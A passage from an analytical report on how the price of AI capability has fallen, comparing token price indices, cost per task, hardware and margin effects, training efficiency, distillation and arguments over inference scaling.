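The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its own index, which André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*. They report that quality-adjusted prices fell by 80% on average in two years, and that each month cheaper or better models replaced about 30% of the models with the best combinations of price and quality. Zhu dates the 80% fall to the period from March 2023 to January 2025, which is a fall of about 0.88 a year in logs, or 2.4x a year. The OECD index isn't directly comparable with Zhu's because it covers image and audio models as well as text, and almost all of that period comes before Zhu's index begins.

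The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, updates the index for language models alone. It reports a fall of nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 2x a year.

The methodological note for the OECD's *AIKoD data* explains that the quality score is an average of benchmark results, including MMLU and GPQA, both of which Zhu flagged. The price is a 3:1 average of input and output prices, adjusted for reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but usually doesn't see. As described in the note, the adjustment multiplies the output price by the visible tokens' share of all output tokens, which lowers the price when it should raise it. For a model that writes 1,000 visible tokens out of 10,000, this would cut the output price to a tenth, although the customer pays for ten tokens per visible one. The note may just state the ratio upside down, but if the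 index uses it as written, reasoning models look far too cheap.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, doubt that hedonic regressions suit AI, because the method needs a stable set of measurable product features and AI often improves in jumps. In this preliminary draft, they instead divide each model's token price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They fitted trends to 19 launches of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026, giving less weight to six that they considered overpriced. Token prices fell 24.5% a year, and prices divided by capability score fell 38.5%, close to Zhu's 40%.

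The match may be a coincidence. Dividing by a score only makes sense if a score of zero means no capability, and the zero on this index is arbitrary. By the draft's growth rates, the index rose from about 121 to 159 over the three years, or 31%. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the order and the distances unchanged, but the same rise would be nearly threefold, from 21 to 59. A hedonic regression doesn't have this problem because it only uses differences in capability. The size of the adjustment is also doubtful. A 31% rise in capability would adjust the draft's March 2026 token price of $21 to about $16, but the draft gives about $8.

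### The price of a completed task

All of these indices track the price of tokens. The OECD brief warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI could rise even as tokens get cheaper. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew this claim in November.

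To get a price per task, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then ran the same regressions. The results differ in direction. The single regression over all the data shows a rise of 0.31 a year from April 2025, seven-month windows show a rise of 0.79 from September 2025, and 13-month windows show a fall of 0.48 from March 2026. All the intervals include zero. The interval for the single regression runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the price per task could have nearly halved in a year or more than quadrupled.

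The token counts are the main weakness. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. Two thirds of the per-task observations therefore rely on a token count from a later date, and the data can't show whether a model's token use changed over its lifetime.

The revised paper also neither supports nor contradicts the 13x-a-year fall in the cost of a fixed score that Emberson and Roodman found. The per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost at some point in that study between April 2025 and July 2026. An index that leaves out the other 73 could miss most of the fall even if the 13x were exactly right.

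### Why 1.67x and 13x can both be right

The studies of run cost found falls of 5x to 13x a year, which on a log scale is three to five times as fast as Zhu's 0.51. This is partly because Zhu's index counts every model on sale, including old ones that few well-informed buyers would choose and whose prices providers rarely cut. When a weak old model still costs as much as a strong new one, the gradient gets flatter and the index adjusts less for the new model's capability.

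The MIT group also found that prices fell more slowly across all models than among those on the price-score frontier. Zhu has stronger evidence, from 56 models with recorded usage on OpenRouter in 2025. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 in logs, or about 7x, when all models were weighted equally, and by 3.07, or about 22x, when they were weighted by their share of tokens. A matched-model index of the same models rose.

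These rates are within or above the range from the fixed-score studies. Weighting by usage can't be the main reason they are so much higher than 0.51, since the equal-weighted rate is already nearly four times as high. The subset differs from the main sample in its models, period and form of regression, and Zhu's data can't separate these effects. The subset also covers only traffic that went through one marketplace.

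Tracking the cheapest model isn't enough to explain the gap either. Zhu tracked the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell by 0.46 a year in log terms, or 1.6x, slightly slower than the main index. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, or 2.3x, though that estimate ranges from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on the capability draws.

The period probably matters more here. By January 2025, about 14 models were already above the lower threshold and 7 above the higher one, so competition had probably removed much of the early premium. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Zhu's period also leaves out 2024 and ends with seven flat months, while the 13x is an average since 2023.

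Zhu's main index also measures price per token rather than cost per task, so it misses savings from using fewer tokens, such as GPT-5.2's on FrontierMath. It overstates savings from models such as o1-mini, whose tokens are cheap but whose answers are long.

A statistical agency would want an index that covers the whole market, as Zhu's does, but weights each model by what customers spend on it. Public data don't include that spending for the full period. They also don't show the discounts that large customers negotiate, so even a well-weighted index would track list prices and could miss changes in what companies pay.

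## Why the cost falls: hardware, competition, compute, energy and speed

A price can fall because chips got cheaper, because sellers settled for smaller profits, or because models needed less computing to give the same answers. Only the last of these is progress in AI itself, and a price list doesn't separate them. What a buyer pays for a benchmark run is a product of four terms:

price of a run = tokens × computing per token × cost of computing × markup

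A markup of 1 means the seller only covers its costs. Because the terms multiply, their yearly changes do too. If computing gets 1.4x cheaper in a year, markups shrink by 1.2x and the price falls 5x, then improvements in the models and the software that runs them account for the remaining factor of about 3.

### What remains after margins and hardware

Gundlach and colleagues made this calculation in *The Price of Progress*. To remove markups, they used only open-weight models, since competition between hosts should keep prices for these models near cost. They then divided by the yearly fall in hardware costs. The table covers models on the price-score frontier from April 2024 to November 2025.

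| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice papers |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Shrinking margins (all models divided by open-weight) | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Remainder | 3.2x | 3.3x |

On a log scale, shrinking profit margins account for 9% of the price fall on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME. Factors other than hardware and profit account for 70% and 48%. The group calls these factors algorithmic progress, but they include better training data.

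These estimates are loose, with 90% intervals for the remainder of 1.5x to 6.8x on GPQA Diamond and 1.4x to 7.9x on AIME. The row for margins probably understates their effect, because the rate for all models includes the open-weight ones. If hosts competed harder over these 19 months, some of the fall in open-weight prices also came from shrinking profit.

The remainder also applies only to the best open-weight models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2x a year. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware gives 0.85, which means the cost would otherwise have risen. The interval, 0.4x to 1.7x, is consistent with modest progress but not with 3x.

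The hardware divisor also has a problem. Gundlach and colleagues write that the cost of a fixed amount of computing drops by 30% a year, so $1 of computing costs 70 cents a year later, a factor of 1.43. Their source, Rahman (2024), is titled *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, which is a different quantity. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the factor is 1.30, and the remainder rises to 3.5x on GPQA Diamond and 3.6x on AIME.

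A newer estimate brings the figure back down. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, and found that performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Dividing by 1.49 gives 3.1x on both tests.

However, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Most of the MIT data come from the fast period, and dividing by 2 would leave only 2.3x. That probably overcorrects, because Epoch AI's series tracks newly sold chips, and hosts in 2025 were still running many older ones. The series also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach.

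The MIT group's earlier post did not need this division, because its mid-2025 prices put old and new models on roughly the same hardware. Gundlach and colleagues got 11.8x a year from the post's score bands, and 3x to 4x for open-weight models from regressions that controlled for the MMLU-Pro score. So 3x is near the bottom of what this approach can give, and the choice of method affects the estimate more than the choice of hardware figure.

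### Energy and model size

Energy use doesn't depend on anyone's profit margin, and researchers can measure it directly. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, measures it for models that run on people's own machines. Gundlach and colleagues report that the paper found a 3.1x gain between 2023 and 2025 with the hardware held constant, and they present this gain as similar to their own remainder.

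If 3.1x is the total gain over two years, the yearly rate is about 1.8x, well below 3x a year. In their conclusions, Gundlach and colleagues compare the energy result with the 1.7x a year they found for the lowest-scoring models on GPQA Diamond, which is a closer match.

Model size is another measure that doesn't depend on prices. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to produce each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for each token.

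The MIT group considers active parameters the most important factor in the price of serving a model. Both the number of calculations per token and the amount of data the chip has to fetch from memory are proportional to them. The group therefore divides price falls into reductions in the active parameters needed for a given score and reductions in the cost per parameter. One technique that reduces the cost per parameter is storing intermediate results so that the chip doesn't recalculate them. The number of active parameters needed fell at very different rates for high and low MMLU-Pro scores. The cost per parameter fell relatively little for high-scoring models, which the group took as a sign that known techniques could still make them cheaper.

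*The Price of Progress* finds that mixture-of-experts models make up much of the price-score frontier for open-weight models at middle and high costs. Dense models are the cheapest at low scores but seem to stop improving at about 60% on GPQA Diamond. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove the mixture-of-experts design is responsible, because those models are mostly newer and may have better training data.

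A smaller model isn't always cheaper to use. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released seven and a half months later, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion and scores higher in reasoning mode. But it generated about 60 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Typical hosts charge around $0.60 per million output tokens for the newer model and $0.40 for the older one, so the run cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

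The newer of these two models has a 24th of the active parameters and used seven times as many tokens, so its whole run should need about a third as much computing. The run cost eleven times as much, which means hosts charged more per token for the newer model despite its fewer active parameters. That is hard to explain if open-weight prices closely follow the cost of computing. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but it is a reason for caution about using open-weight prices as a control.

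### Why faster answers cost more

Hosts can lower the cost of each token by delivering tokens more slowly. To produce one token for a user, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The same reading can serve many users, so hosts group requests into batches. A larger batch spreads the cost of reading over more users, but each step takes longer, so everyone gets their tokens more slowly.

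In a simplified version, each step takes a fixed time m for the reading plus a small time k for every user in the batch. With B users:

time per step = m + k × B

machine time per token = m / B + k

Suppose m is 10 milliseconds, k is 0.1 milliseconds and the machine costs one cent a second to run. These numbers are invented, and real systems have other limits, such as memory for long conversations.

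| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | $51.00 |
| 20 | 83 | $6.00 |
| 200 | 33 | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | 9 | $1.10 |

Raising a user's speed from 33 to 83 tokens per second makes each token four times as expensive, and raising it to 98 multiplies the cost by another 8.5. No batch size on this machine gives a user more than 100 tokens per second or brings the cost below $1. Gundlach and colleagues cite Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) on this trade-off between speed and cost. Customers see it in offers such as GPT-6 Astra's fast mode, which costs twice as much.

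The table also suggests why a model on a laptop, which usually serves one person at a time, misses a large saving that data centres get.

A falling price could therefore just mean slower service. If the cheapest host moved from batches of 20 to batches of 200, the recorded price would fall fourfold with the same model on the same machine. The MIT group recognised this problem and thinks many hosts set their prices with fast responses in mind. It used the lowest price for each model, hoping that the cheapest hosts make similar choices. That keeps premium fast services out of the data, but it doesn't show whether the cheapest service got slower.

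For a whole task, the wait depends on the length of the answer as well:

time to finish ≈ tokens written / tokens per second

A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens takes five minutes at 33 tokens per second and two minutes at 83. Many reasoning steps have to follow one another, so adding chips doesn't always make the model faster.

The price and response time for a fixed score can change by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Luna has the same GPQA Diamond score as the older Gemini 3 Pro at a tenth of the list price, but on Vals AI's leaderboard it took only about a tenth less time to respond. The improvement would be much more noticeable to someone running the test overnight than to someone waiting for each answer.

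### Computing needed to train to a fixed result

Researchers measured the cost of training to a fixed result before anyone tracked the price of tokens. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won wide attention for labeling photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much computing later networks needed to match it. They counted floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers:

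training compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes through the data

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" counted the computing needed to train a network to match AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four passes with half the computing per pass, a total reduction of 44x. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, growing about 1.7x a year. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, would have given 11x over the same seven years.

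Counting operations removes hardware prices and profits from the comparison, but the result still depends on the baseline. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts during training. This small change often raised measured efficiency by 2x to 4x but hardly affected final accuracy.

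Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. The computing needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years. For a higher ImageNet standard, that of a network called ResNet-50, it fell 10-fold in four years. DAWNBench, a competition to train the network cheaply, used the same standard, and the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing and software that kept the chips busier all contributed to that 184-fold drop, and the price alone does not separate their effects.

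Hernandez and Brown also briefly looked at the compute needed to run the networks. The operations needed to classify an image at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, halving about every 15 months. They had few data points, so they only suggested that training and running efficiency improve at similar rates.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a more recent example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a prediction error (loss) of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the chips never change, neither hardware progress nor prices can affect the record.

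| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| Early to mid-2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

The first three times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the fourth from *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), and the last from a social-media post copied by Backlist. The record time fell about 35-fold in roughly two years. It fell 15-fold by January 2025 but only another 2.3-fold in the next 17 months, or about 1.8x a year. The price of a fixed score also falls fastest soon after a model first reaches that score.

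Competitors have put a lot of effort into one small target, and the returns are shrinking. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked on a separate track, which counts training steps. Over two weeks, the agents carried out about 10,000 runs, used roughly 14,000 hours of chip time, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. A training run for the main record takes about ten minutes of chip time in total, so savings like these would matter only if they carried over to much larger models.

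Training to a fixed benchmark score, rather than a fixed loss, brings data quality into the comparison. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now reaches GPT-2's score on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, about 2.5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) offers a possible breakdown:

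| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5x |
| Better training data | 8x |

The split is an informed guess by someone who claims no expertise in training these models. The hardware factor has the firmest basis because it compounds a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar over seven years. Data gets the largest share because GPT-2 trained on web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat uses educational text selected with far more care.

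### Why language models became more efficient to train

The computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance is usually estimated to fall by a factor of about three each year. This figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions produced this gain.

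Researchers trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9x as efficient as the starting design, an older kind of network called an LSTM. Including estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total below 100x.

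The missing gain seems to depend on scale. Two changes helped larger models more. The first was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the design nearly all language models now use. Transformers were 7.9x as efficient as LSTMs at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one. Extending that trend to the amount of computing developers used in 2023 gives 352x. The second was a correction to how developers balance model size against training data, which adds a factor of 3.7x at that scale. Together with 2.6x from everything else, the total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

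The total relies heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the total also depends heavily on the exact slope measured for LSTMs. In an abstract for the ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a figure of 6,930x, twice the one in the paper's later revision.

If the pattern holds, the measured rate of progress depends largely on the baseline. For example, the efficiency advantage of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, simply because the models are getting bigger. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so measured against that baseline there is no progress.

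The cheap models that later reach a fixed score are usually small. At small scales, the paper estimates that ten years of better algorithms might have given only a 20x gain, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over a decade. New training algorithms of this kind therefore can't explain much of a tenfold price drop in one year.

Better training data probably explains more of the fall than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the computing that each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and data together were only about 15x as efficient as the oldest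 pair, or 1.57x a year, well short of the 44x that multiplying the two gains would give.

Patel and Han give reasons why their result may be too low for the largest models, which benefit more from changes that keep long training runs stable. Careful data selection may also matter most for small models, because they have little capacity to spare for useless data. This makes the result more relevant to cheap models with a fixed target.

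### Catch-up progress

All these rates are much slower than those for whole models since 2023. Public data allow a rough estimate of how quickly developers match a capability that another model has already shown. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models, and Artificial Analysis scores them on its Intelligence Index. For each score, the estimate uses the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fits a line to the logarithm of that compute over time.

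For models from March 2023 to September 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16x a year across scores. A weighted average, which gives more weight to scores that several models had reached, is close to 60x. At these rates, the compute needed halved every two to three months.

The average covers very different rates. The compute needed for a score of 20 fell 8.6x a year, while the compute needed for 45 fell about 30,000x a year. The second rate starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, which used an exceptionally large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level using far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rate is so high because the series began with a compute-heavy model, not because training methods improved that much in a week.

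Dropping both Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, lowers the weighted average to about 44x but leaves the median at 16x, which makes the median the safer number. A subtler objection is that catching up with a wasteful model is easier than catching up with an efficient one, so a single rate describes neither case.

The estimates of training compute are uncertain too. Many companies don't publish the figure, so the data leave out important models, including OpenAI's o1. The method picks the lowest compute for each score, so an underestimate can set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless that model was the first to reach the score. Developers may also have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks in the index.

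Training compute has also become an incomplete measure of cost. Many of the later models reason at length, so they reach a score with less training but more computing for every answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B but cost more to run on the index. A developer who trains such a model saves money, but a customer who sends it millions of questions may not.

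It seems plausible that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 10x to 20x a year over this period, though the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Even the low end is well above the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues found. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the newer data also include the effect of everything developers do afterwards.

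### Distillation

One reason catching up can be so fast is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gets worked examples, explanations and answers that would be expensive to collect from people. A developer can also have a reasoning model produce long solutions, then train another model to reach the answers with shorter reasoning.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the MIT group's estimate that the cost of running models falls 3x a year, and proposes that distillation is the main cause. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs. A small model can then reach a score that used to require a large one, which lowers the price of that score even if the network design and training algorithm stay the same.

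The argument fits several of the findings. Small open-weight models keep passing old thresholds, and prices fall fastest at high scores, where there have only recently been models to copy. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible cause of these faster falls, along with mixture-of-experts designs. But no direct measurement supports the claim. Companies rarely disclose which models they distilled or from what, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the 3x distillation explains.

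Distillation also makes it harder to measure how much compute a score requires. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and another 10²⁴ to train a small one on its outputs. If the small model matches the large one on a benchmark, the compute needed for that score appears to have fallen a hundredfold, although the two models together took 1% more compute than the large one alone. Counting only the small model's compute is reasonable if someone else built the large model, or if its maker would have built it anyway. But that figure is misleading as an estimate of the compute needed to build the small model without the large one.

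The cause of the fall also affects how long it can last. If better algorithms and data cause most of it, the price of a fixed score could keep dropping after the largest models stop improving. If distillation is the main cause, small models would gradually exhaust the gains from training on large models' outputs, and labs could slow competitors down by restricting access to their best models' outputs. Further price falls would then depend on somebody continuing to pay for larger and better models.

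## Scores under a spending limit and the rising cost of the best models

If small models learn mostly from the outputs of large ones, the price of an old score can fall quickly while each new record costs more than the last. One way to check for this is to reverse the measure. Instead of fixing a score and following its price, researchers can fix a budget and follow the score:

best score at budget B = the highest score among models whose run cost is at most B

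A score at a fixed budget has a ceiling, like any other score, so it lacks the main advantage of a price. But it shows whether someone who never spends more still gets better models, which a falling price can't show.

### GPQA Diamond under a price cap

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best GPQA Diamond score under several price limits in their data up to November 2025. The best score kept rising without a limit but flattened out under the limits, and progress was slower at the lower limits.

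On the practice AIME papers and SWE-bench Verified, the limits made little difference. At one point, a model costing $0.10 on AIME matched what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier. A tenfold fall every three months would compound to 10,000-fold in a year, so this was a single jump rather than a trend.

The flat stretch on GPQA Diamond didn't last. By Roodman and Bye's figures, GPT-5.6 Luna could complete the whole test for about eight cents in mid-2026 and get 81% of the questions right, a score no earlier model had reached so cheaply. Eight cents is also the median price of the models that were ever on the MIT group's price-score frontier.

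A low limit can also hide progress by the newest models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gave up to 12 models far more tokens than testers usually allow. The extra tokens helped on some tests and hardly at all on others:

| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
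|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later models mostly kept gaining as the spending limit rose. A tight limit would have made the generations look more alike than they were. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain, though, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied by about 11 points either way. The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct.

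These limits are in tokens, whereas a fixed limit in dollars gives models more tokens to reason with each year as token prices fall. If prices fall fourfold in a year, a $1 budget buys four times as many tokens as before.

### How much of the gain comes from spending

The MIT group also estimated how quickly scores rise when spending stays the same. It fitted two equations to the same models, one with only the date and one that also included the run cost:

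logit(score) = a + b × t

logit(score) = a + b × t + c × log(run cost)

In the first equation, b is the yearly gain in score on the logit scale. In the second, it is the yearly gain at a constant run cost. The three groups of models are those on the price-score frontier, those that set a record score, and all models.

| Test | Models | Data points | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
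| GPQA Diamond | Frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME practice papers | Frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME practice papers | Record-setting | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

Over a year, a gain of 1.30 logits would take a model from 50% to 79%, and a gain of 0.68 logits would take it to 66%. From this difference, the group concludes that roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher spending.

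The group also compared the record-setting models, without any adjustment, with the frontier models at constant cost. The record-setting models progressed 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME, so scores at a fixed budget kept up with the records fairly well on the last two tests.

The coefficients also explain why GPQA Diamond is different. The group's fits are consistent with one another only if its logarithm of cost is to base 10, so c is the gain from spending ten times as much. That gain is 0.57 logits on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 on AIME, so extra spending raised scores less on GPQA Diamond, but spending there rose much faster. Controlling for price lowers the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond by 0.62 logits. Dividing this by 0.57 gives 1.09, which corresponds to run costs rising about 12-fold each year. The same calculation gives only about a twofold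 yearly rise for frontier models on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

The claim that half of progress is spending is based on a correlation across different models, and an expensive model usually differs from a cheap one in its size and training as well as in how much text it generates. If every developer had frozen its spending, progress might have slowed by more or less than half. The other half reflects cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins as well as better models, because lower prices let a constant budget buy more.

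The claim doesn't hold for the record-setting models, whose yearly gain on GPQA Diamond is 1.00 with or without the price control. But that result comes from fitting an equation with three coefficients to only seven models. On AIME, the estimate of c for the five record-setting models is negative, which would mean that spending more lowers the score. These groups are too small to show how much of the best models' progress came from spending.

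The same fit also implies that prices fall faster than the group's main estimate of 5.3x a year. If a year adds 0.68 logits and a tenfold increase in spending adds 0.57, then the price of reaching the same score falls about 16-fold a year. Both estimates use the same data, but this fit predicts the score from the price, while the main estimate predicts the price from the score. With this much scatter, the two methods give different rates, as with the regressions on WeirdML.

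### Cheaper tokens and more expensive records

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best available model on these three tests rose by 3x to 18x a year. Over the same period, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by 5x to 12x a year among frontier models.

Both can happen if each new record takes many more tokens than the last. Suppose the price per token falls fourfold each year, while the model that sets the record writes 20 times as many tokens as the previous year's record-setter:

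| Year | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question for the record | Cost per question of the record | Cost per question of the year 0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 | 1,000 | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| 1 | $4 | 20,000 | 8 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 2 | $1 | 400,000 | 40 cents | 0.1 cents |

After two years, always using the best model costs 25 times as much, while reaching the year 0 score costs a sixteenth as much. A token price index would show only the 16-fold fall.

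Gundlach and colleagues worry that the rising cost of record benchmark scores could slow AI developers down. The later stages of training require large numbers of model answers, which could become too expensive to produce quickly. They also worry that access to the best models could narrow to customers with large budgets.

A small gain in score can be very expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested AI agents on long research and engineering tasks in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. A buyer limited to $20 per task would have given up 0.018 in score and saved more than four fifths of the money.

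That small difference may matter more to a buyer who needs the same result every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks and calculated two costs. One was total spending divided by the number of successful attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest at 12.7 cents. The other was total spending divided by the number of tasks a model completed in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra was eighth cheapest on the first measure and second cheapest on the other.

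Small differences in reliability add up over many attempts. Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an expensive one costs 40 cents and succeeds 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 12% for the cheap model and 82% for the expensive one.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per successful attempt | 11 cents | 40 cents |
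| Cost of 20 attempts | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Cost per task completed all 20 times | $16.45 | $9.78 |

The expensive model costs almost four times as much by one measure and about 40% less by the other. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a real model with a 90% success rate would probably complete far more than 12% of them every time, and the gap would be smaller.

Much of the improvement in newer models is also in reliability. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six tests they could compare, solved tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The price per correct answer includes the cost of failed attempts, so it reflects some of the gain in consistency. But by this measure, a model that is right half the time is as good as one that is always right and costs twice as much per attempt.

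### Ord's argument that each use stays expensive

Most of the rise in tokens comes from reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. The models attempt problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens the behavior that led to correct ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and SWE-bench Verified scores rose without much extra spending because this training doesn't directly increase the cost of running a model.

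Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues almost the opposite in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. He drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. That gap is the gain from training when answer length is held fixed, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

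| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| AIME practice papers | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens, and the customer pays for them every time. AIME scores depended most on longer answers, which makes the MIT group's explanation for that test doubtful. More likely, small, cheap reasoning models soon learned to write long answers too, so a fixed budget could buy them. Ord's comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and he notes that it doesn't show what happens from one generation of reasoning models to the next.

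*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 to compare the gains from longer outputs with those from more training. Letting the model write 100 times as much raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much computing.

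The first of these results agrees with the MIT data. Going from 20% to 80% over two tenfold increases is a gain of 2.8 logits, or 1.4 per tenfold increase, compared with the MIT group's figure of 1.5 for AIME.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total computing used in training at first, because it was a tiny part of that total. If it uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. But once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a factor of 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concludes that most of the remaining gains will have to come from longer answers, which cost more on every use.

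### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026. He agrees that new abilities often need long answers and that customers pay for these at first, but disagrees that the cost lasts, because the price of any given ability falls quickly after a model first shows it.

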